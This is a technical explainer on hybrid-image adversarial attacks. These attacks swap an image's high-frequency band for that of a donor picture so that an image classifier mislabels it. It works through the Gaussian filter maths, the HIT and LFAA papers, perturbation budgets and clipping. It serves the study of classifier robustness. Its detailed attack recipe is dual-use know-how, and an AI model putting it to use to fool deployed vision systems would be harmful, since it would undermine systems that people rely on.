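# Hybrid-image attacks: making adversarial examples by replacing an image's high-frequency band

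## Spatial frequency, hybrid images and adversarial examples

A hybrid-image attack tries to make an image classifier mislabel a picture. A classifier, here always a neural network, assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. The attacker keeps the coarse content of one picture but replaces its fine detail with that of another photograph, a drawn pattern or the output of a second network. If the attack works, the scene keeps its overall look but the classifier's label changes. The method combines a technique from research on human vision with more recent work on the errors of neural networks.

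### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency measures how often brightness alternates across an image. In a photograph of a pale dog on a dark carpet, the dog's outline produces one slow alternation from left to right, from dark to bright and back to dark, so it has a low spatial frequency. Inside the outline, strands of fur and the gaps between them produce many quick, faint alternations, so the fur has a high spatial frequency.

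Spatial frequency is measured in cycles, where one cycle is a bright stretch plus the dark stretch beside it. If the photograph is 300 pixels wide, the dog against the carpet makes roughly one cycle per image width, or 0.003 cycles per pixel. Fur that repeats every three pixels makes 100 cycles per image width, or 0.33 cycles per pixel. The highest frequency a pixel grid can hold is 0.5 cycles per pixel, reached when adjacent pixels alternate between bright and dark. For this photograph, that is 150 cycles per image width.

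*Hybrid images* (Oliva, Torralba and Schyns, 2006) measures spatial frequency in cycles per image because that number does not depend on the image's resolution. If the dog image is shrunk to 150 pixels across before classification, its outline stays at one cycle per image. The fur is at 100 cycles per image, but 150 pixels can represent at most 75, so resizing removes the fur before any attack or defence begins.

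A photograph contains both slow and quick alternations between light and dark. *Coarse blobs or fine edges?* (Oliva and Schyns, 1997) explains that, by Fourier's theorem, an image can be written as a sum of waves that differ in frequency, strength, position and angle. A low-pass filter keeps the waves below some frequency, and a high-pass filter keeps those above it. Blurring is a low-pass filter that replaces each pixel with an average over its neighbourhood, so the strands of the dog's fur and the gaps between them average out, leaving a pale blob.

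The blurred version is the image's low band, and subtracting it from the original leaves the high band. The cutoff is the frequency at which the low-pass filter halves a wave's amplitude, and it marks the boundary between the two bands. This boundary is gradual because the filter weakens waves near the cutoff without removing them.

Swapping high bands transfers some of an object's shape along with its texture. Attack papers often equate the low band with shape and the high band with texture, as *LFAA* (Wang, Shi and Wang, 2023) does, but this is only roughly right. The border between dog and carpet is an abrupt step, which contains high frequencies as well as low ones, so the high band keeps a thin line along the dog's outline together with the fur. Oliva and Schyns used a picture whose high band came from a highway scene, and its fine edges were enough to suggest cars, road signs and lamps.

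### Where hybrid images come from

A hybrid image is made by adding the low-frequency band of one picture to the high-frequency band of another. Schyns and Oliva (1994) proposed the method in *From Blobs to Boundary Edges* to study why people identify a whole scene about as fast as a single object, even though a scene contains many objects, shadows and clutter. One explanation is that the visual system processes the coarse layout, which is often typical of a kind of scene, before the fine edges.

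A hybrid image can test that idea because its coarse and fine content come from different scenes, so a viewer's answer indicates which band they used. In an ordinary photograph, both bands show the same scene and would lead to the same answer. One of the 1994 pictures combined the coarse content of a city with the fine content of a highway, so "city" meant that the viewer had used the low band and "highway" the high one. Viewers tended to favour the coarse scene at very short exposures and the fine one at longer exposures. In their 1997 paper, Oliva and Schyns asked whether that order is fixed or can change with the task.

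Oliva, Torralba and Schyns turned the laboratory stimulus into a method for making pictures that change with viewing distance. They showed faces that change expression as the viewer steps back and text that only someone close to the screen can read. They also found that some pairs of pictures don't work. If the eyes and mouths of two faces don't line up, the face that should vanish stays faintly visible.

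The best-known hybrid combines Albert Einstein's face in the high band with Marilyn Monroe's in the low band, so a viewer at reading distance sees Einstein, and one who squints or walks away sees Monroe. Oliva made it for the *New Scientist* issue of 31 March 2007, according to Open Culture's *Do You See Marilyn Monroe or Albert Einstein in This Photo?* (2015).

All of this work was about human vision. None of it was meant to fool a machine, and there was no limit on how much a hybrid image could differ from either of its source images.

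### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered to make a neural network give the wrong output. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that they could make a network misclassify an image with a barely perceptible change, computed by maximizing the network's prediction error. The same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on a different subset of the data.

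Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick way to compute such changes, the fast gradient sign method. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is a number that grows as the network's output gets further from a given label, and its gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$ tells, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. With $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the network's weights, the attacker computes

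$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)).$$

Each pixel value moves by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the network's loss. In the standard illustration, the classifier labels an altered image of a panda as a gibbon, though a person still sees the same panda. To push the image towards a chosen label $t$, the attacker replaces $y$ with $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) presents both versions. Both compute the change from the network's own gradient, whereas a hybrid-image attack can take it from a picture unrelated to the network.

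The alteration has to be small, or the error means little. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) makes the point that a wrong output would be trivial if the altered picture did not resemble the original. Researchers measure smallness with a norm, a single number that sums up the perturbation $\delta$, which is the finished image minus the image under attack. Two norms matter here:

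$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which combines the changes to all pixels.

In an image of four grey pixels, changing only one pixel by 8 gives an L-infinity norm of 8 and an L2 norm of 8. Changing all four pixels by 4 halves the L-infinity norm to 4 but leaves the L2 norm at $\sqrt{4 \times 16} = 8$. A limit on the L-infinity norm therefore allows a faint change spread over the whole image, which is the kind of change made by replacing the high-frequency band.

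The budget, written $\epsilon$, is the limit an attacker accepts on the L-infinity norm. Wang, Shi and Wang allow 16 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, about 6% of the range. Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1, where the same budget is 0.063. Success rates are comparable only if the budgets match, and converting an L2 figure into an L-infinity one requires the images themselves.

An untargeted attack succeeds when the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier gives the label the attacker chose in advance. The success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds.

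Untargeted success is much easier to achieve than targeted success. ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of these experiments, has 1,000 classes, so a classifier that picked labels at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time but would give the attacker's chosen label only 0.1% of the time. An attack can therefore reach a high untargeted rate by destroying the image's useful detail without adding anything recognisable, whereas a high targeted rate requires the new detail to carry information about a particular class.

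The choice of test images also matters, because classifiers mislabel some unaltered photographs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, used only images that all their normally trained networks had labelled correctly before the attack, so those networks' existing errors were not counted as attack successes.

### What the attacker may know

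How impressive an attack's success rate is depends on what the attacker had access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the full network, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. This is a good way to find a network's weakest point, but the owner of a commercial system is unlikely to share the weights.

In a query-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the model's weights but can send it images and read its outputs. The attack is score-based if the system returns a probability for each label, and decision-based if it returns only the top label, which gives the attacker much less information. Zhang and colleagues object that queries take time and money, and that a long run of nearly identical images is likely to arouse suspicion.

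Szegedy and colleagues had noticed that errors carry over between networks, and a transfer-based attack uses this to avoid queries. The attacker makes the adversarial example on a surrogate model, a network they can inspect, and then tries it on the target. How well this works depends on how similar the two networks are, which the attacker usually cannot check. Papers call both query-based and transfer-based attacks "black-box", so the term alone does not specify what an attacker could do.

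In a no-box attack, the attacker cannot access or query the target model and has no pretrained surrogate model for its task. Zhang and colleagues add a further condition, that the attack must not depend on the distribution of the training data. They say one earlier group had attempted a no-box attack, but only "in a loose sense", because it collected a small number of images and trained its own surrogate on them. Readers should therefore check which version of the term a paper means. Under the strict version, the attacker has little to work with beyond general knowledge of how image networks behave.

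### The attack and its history

A hybrid-image attack combines a source image, such as a photograph of a cat, with a donor image, such as a photograph of a bull mastiff. The attacker blurs the source until the whiskers and fur disappear, then subtracts a blurred copy of the donor from the donor itself, which leaves the short coat, the creases of the muzzle and the edges of the ears. The attacker adds the two results, cuts any pixel change that exceeds the budget back to the budget, and gives the image to a classifier. The attack fails if the classifier still assigns the cat's label. Any other label is an untargeted success, and "bull mastiff" is also a targeted success.

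Unlike the Einstein and Monroe picture, the attack must stay within a budget. Zhang and colleagues point out that a hybrid made to confuse human viewers has no such limit, and that confusing people does not guarantee an error by a network. Under a budget, the attacker cannot replace the high band completely, so the image keeps some of the cat's detail and gains only some of the mastiff's.

In 2020, Li, Zhang and colleagues described an early version of the swap, *F-mixup*, which replaced a ring of frequencies in one image with the same ring from another. They reasoned that human vision is insensitive to high frequencies and that networks can use them. Their attacker could query the target but saw only its top label, and they measured the change to the image with the L2 norm. They attacked VGG16, a convolutional network (one that scans an image with small learned filters), on CIFAR-10, a collection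 of tiny pictures in ten classes. The paper was presented at the pattern-recognition conference ICPR 2020 on 11 January 2021.

In March 2022 Zhang and colleagues published Hybrid Image Transformation, or HIT, and named hybrid images as the source of the idea. The high-frequency bands of other photographs had performed poorly in their tests, so they replaced the donor photograph with concentric circles, squares and rhombuses drawn in ordinary plotting software. HIT is untargeted, works in the strict no-box setting and needs no training. Its main no-box experiments allow a perturbation budget of 25.5, which is a tenth of the pixel range and well above the 16 used by Wang, Shi and Wang.

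LFAA (Low-Frequency Adversarial Attack) followed in October 2023. Its name is slightly misleading, because the attack keeps the source image's low band and adds a perturbation, much of which is high-frequency texture. Wang and colleagues first tried replacing the source's high band with that of a bull mastiff photo, and judged the untargeted results promising but the targeted ones unsatisfactory. They then trained a generator, a network that outputs an image-sized pattern for a requested class, and added its output to the source's low band. LFAA is a transfer-based attack because the generator learns from a surrogate model.

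Wang and colleagues also said that HIT cannot be targeted at a chosen label. Zhang and colleagues had earlier thought targeted attacks might be possible if the drawn pattern shared features with the target class.

Both papers tested networks that were already some years old. The ten normally trained ImageNet classifiers in the HIT experiments are convolutional designs from 2014 to 2018, and the six in LFAA's main comparison come from papers published between 2015 and 2017. The reported success rates apply to networks of that generation, and the attacks would need to be tested separately on classifiers in use in 2026.

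Later work mixes frequencies within gradient attacks. *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples Through Mixed Frequency Inputs* mixes in high-frequency components from other images when computing the gradient, to get a steadier direction at each step. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) mixes an image's frequency representation with a rotated copy of itself, without a donor image.

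## Splitting an image into two bands with a Gaussian filter

HIT and LFAA both separate the two bands by blurring the image with a Gaussian filter. A single whole number, $k$, sets the filter's size and therefore the boundary between the bands. Both papers use $k = 4$ in their main ImageNet experiments.

### The procedure

A Gaussian filter is a square grid of weights, or kernel, with the largest weight in the middle. Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues print the same formula for it:

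$$G_{i,j} = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = k.$$

Here $i$ and $j$ count pixels from the centre and run from $-2k$ to $2k$, so the kernel is $(4k+1)\times(4k+1)$ pixels. With $k = 4$ it is 17 by 17 and has 289 weights. The centre weight is about 0.0100, a weight four pixels to the side is 0.0060, and a corner weight is 0.0002.

To blur an image $x$, the program centres the kernel on each pixel in turn, multiplies the 289 pixel values under it by their weights and adds up the products. This operation is convolution, written $*$, and the two bands are

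$$x_{\text{low}} = G * x, \qquad x_{\text{high}} = x - G * x.$$

The two bands sum to exactly $x$, because the blurred copy is added once and subtracted once. This holds for any kernel, even a faulty one, so adding the bands back together is a poor test of the filter, though it does catch rounding and file-format errors. The high band contains negative numbers, which an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot hold, so saving the band to one loses the dark side of every edge. Georgia Tech's *Project 1* (2019), a programming assignment on hybrid images, adds 0.5 to the high band for display only. The arithmetic should stay in floating point until the attack has produced the finished image.

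The two-dimensional Gaussian is the product of two one-dimensional ones, so a program can blur along the rows and then down the columns. For a 17 × 17 kernel, this takes 34 multiplications per pixel instead of 289.

### Where the cutoff falls

Blurring a wave leaves its frequency alone and reduces its amplitude. The factor by which the amplitude shrinks is the filter's gain. For a wave of frequency $f$, in cycles per pixel, and a Gaussian that extends without limit, the gain is

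$$A(f) = \int \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\, e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2} \cos(2\pi f t)\, dt = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}.$$

Setting the gain to one half gives the cutoff $f_c$:

$$2\pi^2\sigma^2 f_c^2 = \ln 2, \qquad f_c = \frac{1}{\pi\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}} \approx \frac{0.187}{\sigma}.$$

Substituting this back gives the simpler form $A(f) = 2^{-(f/f_c)^2}$. A wave at half the cutoff keeps 84% of its amplitude in the low band, and one at twice the cutoff keeps 6%. The rest goes to the high band.

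With $k = 4$, the cutoff is 0.047 cycles per pixel, or one cycle every 21 pixels. This is 14 cycles across the width of the 299-pixel-wide images in the HIT experiments. Truncating the kernel at two sigma narrows it slightly, so the half-gain point of the 17 by 17 version is closer to 15 cycles per image width. The table gives values for other choices of $k$, calculated for the untruncated Gaussian. Its last column is relevant to the fault described below.

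| $k$ | Kernel | Cutoff, cycles per pixel | Cutoff, cycles across 299 pixels | Sum of the printed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 5 | 0.187 | 56 | 0.982 |
| 2 | 9 × 9 | 0.094 | 28 | 0.955 |
| 4 | 17 × 17 | 0.047 | 14 | 0.935 |
| 8 | 33 × 33 | 0.023 | 7 | 0.923 |

Fourteen cycles per image width is a low boundary for a "high-frequency" band. The fur in the earlier example, at 100 cycles, is far above it, but so is much of the other detail in an image. For example, when a straight border separates a dark region from one that is 100 grey levels brighter, the filter turns this step into a ramp, and the high band holds the difference between the two. That difference is nearly 50 levels right beside the border, positive on the bright side and negative on the dark side. It falls to 16 levels four pixels away and to about 2 levels eight pixels away. Every sharp outline in the photograph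 therefore appears in the high band as a strong double line, at about half its original contrast.

The high band at $k = 4$ looks more like a line drawing with texture than like texture alone. The low band still shows where the dog is, but locates its border only to within several pixels. Zhang and colleagues call the cutoff of their 17 by 17 filter "relatively low" and count both edges and texture as high-frequency features. When a paper concludes from such a split that a network "relies on texture", the network may therefore also be relying on edges.

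Research on human vision uses a similar boundary. Oliva and colleagues illustrate their method with a low-pass cutoff of 16 cycles per image, and people who view their hybrids up close see the picture in the high band. So a nearby viewer would probably see the donor after a full swap at $k = 4$ with no budget. In an attack, the scene keeps its appearance largely because the budget prevents most of the swap.

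A larger $k$ moves more of the source into the high band, which the attacker replaces. The low band then contains less detail that identifies the true class, but the donor's high band differs more from the source's, and more of the change exceeds the budget. A small $k$ has the opposite effect. At $k = 1$, the high band contains only fine grain and the thinnest lines, and most of the source's recognisable detail survives. Zhang and colleagues found that networks label the low band almost perfectly when the kernel is small and less accurately as it grows. Wang and colleagues chose $k = 4$ because it gave LFAA its highest average targeted success.

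Since $k$ is measured in pixels, its effect depends on the size of the image. Zhang and colleagues also attacked classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft that take images 448 pixels wide, and kept their default filter. At that width, the kernel cuts at 21 cycles per image width. On a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, the same kernel would cut at 1.5 cycles and leave little more than blurred colour. To keep the same split at a different image size, the attacker has to scale sigma with the width.

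The word "cutoff" can be misleading in published code. In the Georgia Tech assignment, the parameter `cutoff_frequency` is the Gaussian's sigma in pixels, with a default of 7, so raising it lowers the actual cutoff frequency.

### Weights that do not sum to one

The weights of an infinite Gaussian sum to 1, so blurring a uniform grey area doesn't change its value. The kernel in both papers stops at two sigma, and the printed formula doesn't rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. For $k = 4$, the 289 weights sum to 0.935, so an area with pixel value 200 becomes 187 in the low band. The other 13 levels go into the high band, which should be zero for a uniform area.

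In a hybrid, this fault gives the result 93.5% of the source's overall brightness plus 6.5% of the donor's. A white wall at 255, combined with a donor of average brightness 128, comes out about 8 levels too dark. That uses half of a budget of 16 without adding any detail. LFAA's generator could learn to compensate, because its output is added to the low band unfiltered, but a photograph or a drawn pattern cannot.

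The fault would also affect experiments that give a network only the high band. With the printed kernel, that band contains a copy of the whole scene, including its coarse layout, at 6.5% of the original contrast. A correct label would therefore be weaker evidence that the network can classify images without low frequencies.

The remedy is to divide every weight by the total. Georgia Tech requires this of its students, who build a kernel with the same size and sigma, and many libraries do it automatically. In OpenCV, a widely used image library, the Gaussian function includes a scale factor for this purpose, as documented in Docs.rs' *Function opencv::imgproc::get_gaussian_kernel*. Intel's library also divides the coefficients by their sum, although its manual omits this step. That explanation comes from a reply on Intel's forum to van Os, a programmer who had asked how to reproduce the library's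 Gaussian filter.

The same may be true of HIT and LFAA, since the formula in a paper may differ from the code that produced the results. The release notes for the *Hybrid Image Transformation Attack* code list OpenCV among the required packages, but that does not establish which kernel the attack used. Anyone reproducing either attack should print the sum of the kernel's weights before comparing success rates.

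Filtering a uniform grey image is a better test than adding the bands back together. The low band should be the same grey, and the high band should be zero everywhere. *Image Filtering and Hybrid Images*, a Brown University student report, builds the high-pass filter as one kernel by subtracting the Gaussian from a kernel that is 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere. The resulting weights must sum to 0 to pass this test, but with the printed formula they sum to 0.065.

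If the programmer gives OpenCV's Gaussian blur function a kernel size but leaves sigma at zero or below, the function calculates sigma from the size. For a 17-pixel kernel, this gives a sigma of 2.9 instead of the intended 4, which raises the cutoff from 14 to 19 cycles across a 299-pixel image.

### Borders and colour

Near the border of the image, part of the kernel extends past the edge, and zero padding fills in the missing pixels with black. At $k = 4$, even with a correctly scaled kernel, a border pixel then loses 45% of its brightness and a corner pixel loses 70%, so a grey of 200 drops to 110 along the edge. The darkening extends eight pixels inwards and affects about a tenth of a 299-pixel image. The lost brightness goes into the high band as a bright frame.

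The Brown University report padded with zeros and describes the effect as minor because the subjects sit in the middle of the picture. That is reasonable for a picture meant for people, but an adversarial example has a limit on how much each pixel can change. A dark frame would use up that limit in a strip that has nothing to do with the donor's detail. Padding with a mirror image of the nearest pixels avoids this problem and passes the grey-image test, which zero padding fails.

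Colour needs little extra work, because the program applies the same kernel separately to the red, green and blue channels. The broad colours of the source stay in its low band, and the donor contributes coloured edges. In PyTorch, a convolution adds its input channels together by default, so the programmer has to set one group per channel. Colour in the high band can be conspicuous, and Oliva and colleagues used it in a hybrid of a bicycle and a motorcycle to make the bicycle stand out at close range.

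### Other ways to split an image

Both attack papers call the Gaussian filter an approximation and mention the Fourier transform as another option. The transform converts the image into its component waves, so a program can keep those below the cutoff, delete those above it and convert the result back into an image. This hard mask gives two bands with no overlap, whereas the Gaussian leaves some of each band in the other. This separation lets an experimenter say exactly which frequencies a network received.

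A filter with an abrupt frequency cutoff causes ringing. Its kernel oscillates, so each sharp border in the image picks up ripples on both sides. The first ripple overshoots by about 9% of the brightness step at the border, or 9 levels for a step of 100. At HIT's cutoff, the ripples would repeat roughly every 21 pixels. A network might respond to these ripples, even though they were not in the original scene. The Fourier transform also treats the image as if its left edge joined its right edge, which creates a false border wherever the two differ.

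Ringing comes from the shape of the mask, not from the transform. NumFys' programming notebook *Hybrid Images. Einstein-Monroe* instead multiplies the Fourier spectrum by a smooth Gaussian high-pass, which is the same filtering as convolution except at the borders. Tougui explains in the course notes *Lab2* that a filter cannot be compact in both space and frequency. The Gaussian is the best compromise. A box filter, which averages a square of pixels with equal weights, has its abrupt edge in space, and a lecture from Taylor University's *Thinking in Frequency* contrasts the "edgy artifacts" it leaves with the smooth result of a Gaussian.

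Wang and colleagues also mention the discrete cosine transform, which writes the image as a sum of cosines. It treats the image as mirrored at its borders, which avoids a false join between left and right, but a hard mask on its coefficients still causes ringing. JPEG compression applies the transform to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, but a split at 14 cycles has to apply it to the whole image. The slowest wave in a JPEG block completes half a cycle in 8 pixels, or 0.0625 cycles per pixel, which is already above HIT's cutoff.

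Wavelets divide an image by direction as well as by frequency. *WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) uses a wavelet transform to split an image into one low-frequency sub-band and three high-frequency ones, for horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The attack uses the target network's gradient to alter chosen sub-bands, and an inverse transform rebuilds the image from all four. Of the several wavelet families tested, Haar, the simplest, did the most damage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it cut a network's accuracy from 87.88% to 58.36%, at least 1.61 percentage points further than any other family.

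Wavelets suit an attacker who wants to change only vertical detail, for example, but they allow only certain cutoffs. Each further level of the transform halves the boundary frequency, from 0.25 cycles per pixel to 0.125 and so on. The first boundary is more than five times as high as HIT's. Anshumaan and colleagues report that an attack on the low sub-band alone left a CIFAR-10 network with 3.11% accuracy, but much of that band would count as high in the HIT and LFAA papers.

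The original recipe for hybrid images differs from the attacks in a simpler respect. Oliva and colleagues give each picture its own Gaussian filter. In the Fourier domain, with $I_1$ supplying the low band and $I_2$ the high band, the hybrid is

$$H = I_1 \cdot G_1 + I_2 \cdot (1 - G_2).$$

Their example pairs a low-pass cutoff of 16 cycles per image with a high-pass cutoff of 24. The gap helps viewers see one image at a time. When they combined an angry man with a stern woman, strongly overlapping filters made the face look ambiguous from close up, while filters with little overlap let each face appear cleanly at its own viewing distance. Another Brown University report creates a similar gap with a sigma of 7 pixels for the low band and 2 pixels for the high band.

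When the two pictures go through separate filters, an image's low and high bands no longer add up to the original. If the same photograph is used for both pictures, a wave at 20 cycles per image, in the middle of the gap between the cutoffs, keeps only 72% of its strength. That loss would use up part of an attacker's perturbation budget before any donor detail was added. HIT uses one filter for both pictures, so a source used as its own donor is unchanged when the two bands are weighted equally.

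## Combining the bands and keeping the change within a budget

Once both pictures have gone through the filter, the attacker adds the source's low band to the donor's high band. With $x$ for the source, $d$ for the donor and $G$ for the Gaussian kernel, the hybrid is

$$h = G*x + (d - G*d).$$

The budget limits the perturbation $\delta = h - x$. Since the source is the sum of its own two bands, its low band cancels:

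$$\delta = (x_{\text{low}} + d_{\text{high}}) - (x_{\text{low}} + x_{\text{high}}) = d_{\text{high}} - x_{\text{high}}.$$

The perturbation is therefore the donor's fine detail minus the source's. It contains neither image's low band, so a donor much brighter than the source uses no extra budget, provided the kernel's weights sum to one. The perturbation is just the donor's detail where the source is smooth, as in a clear sky. Where the donor is smooth, adding the perturbation subtracts the source's detail, which blurs the source.

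The size of the perturbation also depends on how the two high bands line up. Squaring the identity and adding up over all pixels gives

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 = \|d_{\text{high}}\|_2^2 + \|x_{\text{high}}\|_2^2 - 2\,\langle d_{\text{high}}, x_{\text{high}}\rangle,$$

where the last term multiplies the two high bands pixel by pixel and sums the products. If the bands are uncorrelated, the positive and negative products cancel, and

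$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\|d_{\text{high}}\|_2^2 + \|x_{\text{high}}\|_2^2}.$$

The high bands of two unrelated photographs should be nearly uncorrelated. If the photographs are equally detailed, the perturbation is about 1.41 times as large as either high band. Half of its energy (the sum of its squared values) comes from removing the source's detail and half from adding the donor's.

### An example with six pixels

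We can work through the arithmetic on a single row of pixels. The filter is (1, 2, 1)/4, so each blurred value is half the pixel's own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's. We repeat the end pixels to supply their missing neighbours. The source is a dark area next to a bright one, and the donor is a fine stripe.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
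| Source, low band | 100 | 100 | 115 | 145 | 160 | 160 |
| Source, high band | 0 | 0 | −15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Donor | 120 | 140 | 120 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| Donor, low band | 125 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 135 |
| Donor, high band | −5 | 10 | −10 | 10 | −10 | 5 |
| Hybrid | 95 | 110 | 105 | 155 | 150 | 165 |
| Perturbation | −5 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −10 | 5 |
| Perturbation, clipped to 8 | −5 | 8 | 5 | −5 | −8 | 5 |
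| Finished image | 95 | 108 | 105 | 155 | 152 | 165 |

The hybrid still steps from dark to bright in the middle, with the donor's stripe faintly visible on both sides. Its largest change is 10 levels, and a budget of 8 levels reduces two of the six changes.

The L2 norm of the unclipped perturbation is $\sqrt{300}$, or 17.3. The formula for uncorrelated bands would give 30, because each high band has an energy of 450. The norm is lower here because the donor's stripe goes from dark to bright exactly where the source does, so the donor restores part of the detail that the attacker removes. Shifting the donor by one pixel makes the stripe oppose the source's border instead. The perturbation becomes 5, −10, 25, −25, 10, −5, with an L2 norm of 38.7 and a largest change of 25. In a photograph with hundreds of thousands of pixel values, alignments that lower the norm and alignments that raise it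 mostly cancel, but a strong change can still occur wherever a donor edge and a source edge run in opposite directions.

### How large a full swap is

Wang and colleagues justify replacing the high band partly on the grounds that the change is small. They warn that replacing the low band may exceed the budget, but describe high-frequency components as "small perturbations that can be entirely replaced by a targeted texture". Zhang and colleagues disagree, saying in a footnote that the budget rules out a complete replacement. Whether a complete replacement fits the budget depends on how much of a photograph's contrast lies above the cutoff.

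A rough answer comes from a regularity in natural images. The power at a frequency is the squared amplitude of the waves there, and in photographs it falls roughly as $1/f^2$. A two-dimensional image also has more waves at higher frequencies, because the waves of frequency $f$ lie on a circle of circumference $2\pi f$ in the frequency plane. The energy between two frequencies is then

$$\int_{f_1}^{f_2} \frac{1}{f^2}\, 2\pi f \, df = 2\pi \ln\frac{f_2}{f_1},$$

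which depends only on their ratio. Every octave, or doubling of frequency, therefore holds the same energy.

The frequencies in a 299-pixel image run from 1 to 149.5 cycles per image width, a span of 7.2 octaves. A hard cutoff at 14 cycles, the value for $k = 4$, leaves 3.4 of those octaves in the high band, or about 47% of the contrast energy. The Gaussian filter leaves about 42%, because waves just above its cutoff stay partly in the low band. The share drops to about 12% with a cutoff of 65 cycles in a 224-pixel image, one of the cutoffs tested by Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*.

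This estimate is idealised because it assumes the same slope at every frequency. Some measurements support the exponent of 2. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) finds a slope close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies in patches of natural photographs. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies in a photograph of the Botswana savanna, but attributes the spectrum's shape at high frequencies to the camera and later processing. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* (Koch, Denzler and Redies, 2010) found similar behaviour in cartoons and comics, so a drawing does not necessarily have a stronger high band than a photograph.

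ImageNet photographs seem to have less fine detail than this. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measures an exponent of 2.46 for them, fitted over a middle range of frequencies that includes the $k = 4$ cutoff. That is close to the usual value of about 2.4 for natural scenes in *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024). If the ImageNet slope held at all frequencies, the high band's share would be roughly half the first estimate or less:

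| Power falls as | Hard cutoff, 14 cycles in 299 pixels | Gaussian, $k = 4$, 299 pixels | Hard cutoff, 65 cycles in 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/f^2$ | 47% | 42% | 12% |
| $1/f^{2.46}$ | 22% | 19% | 4% |

Individual pictures can differ greatly from both rows. The toolbox paper's range for natural scenes corresponds to exponents from 1.6 to 3.0. With a hard cutoff at 14 cycles, the high band would hold about 71% of the energy at an exponent of 1.6 and about 7% at 3.0.

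Comparing these shares with a budget requires converting them into pixel levels. Parseval's theorem allows this because it guarantees that squared pixel values and squared wave amplitudes give the same L2 norm. *Improving Model Generalization by On-manifold Adversarial Augmentation in the Frequency Domain* (2023) uses the theorem for an orthogonal wavelet transform, but the theorem also holds for a suitably scaled Fourier transform. The conversion also requires the total contrast of a typical picture. PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights* lists standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for the three colour channels of ImageNet images, averaged over a subset of pictures. These are about 58 levels on the scale of 0 to 255.

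The high band has 19% of the energy, so its root-mean-square (RMS) size is $58 \times \sqrt{0.19} \approx 25$ levels. The RMS is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of pixel values, and it measures the typical size of a change. Replacing one such band with another produces a change with an RMS 1.41 times that of the band, or about 36 levels. The $1/f^2$ estimate gives 53 levels.

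A perturbation with a budget of 16 has an RMS of at most 16, which it reaches only if every pixel value changes by the full amount. A full swap at $k = 4$ is therefore two to three times too large on average, and exceeds the budget by far more along strong edges. It would also exceed the budget of 25.5 in HIT's main no-box experiments. Zhang and colleagues are right. Wang and colleagues' description holds only in comparison with replacing the entire picture, which would give an RMS of about 82.

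In the HIT paper, Zhang and colleagues marked the high-frequency regions of an image for a separate analysis by selecting the pixels whose high band exceeded 20 levels. Removing the source's high band would change any of these pixels by more than 20 levels, exceeding a budget of 16 even before the donor's high band is added.

Anyone building hybrids can measure the share on their own images. Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, compute the energy of a frequency band as

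$$E_{\text{band}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{band}} P(f)}{\sum_{f > 0} P(f)},$$

where $P$ is the power and the lower sum leaves out the zero frequency, which represents average brightness. They first convert the image to grey and fade it out towards its borders, which avoids the Fourier transform's false border. For a Gaussian split there is a shorter way, which is to subtract the blurred copy and take the RMS of what remains.

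### What clipping does

Written as a formula, the clip is

$$\text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}(h) = \min(\max(h,\, x - \epsilon),\, x + \epsilon).$$

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) notes that clipping each pixel's change to an L-infinity limit gives the nearest image, in L2 distance, that meets the limit. For a hybrid, the result is the closest permitted image in pixel terms, but not necessarily the one a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

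Clipping keeps changes of up to 16 levels and reduces larger ones to 16. Faint texture therefore comes through intact, but the change at a strong outline is reduced, whether the outline is being added from the donor or removed from the source. In the six-pixel row, clipping lowers the perturbation's energy by only 24%, from 300 to 228.

A photograph loses much more. Suppose the changes in a full swap follow a bell curve with an RMS of 36 levels. A budget of 16 then cuts about 65% of the pixel values and leaves only 16% of the energy. For a bell curve, the clipped signal is a scaled-down copy of the original plus some distortion uncorrelated with it, and the scale equals the share of values that the clip leaves alone. Here that is 0.35, so the finished image is roughly

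$$x_{\text{low}} + 0.65\, x_{\text{high}} + 0.35\, d_{\text{high}} + \text{distortion}.$$

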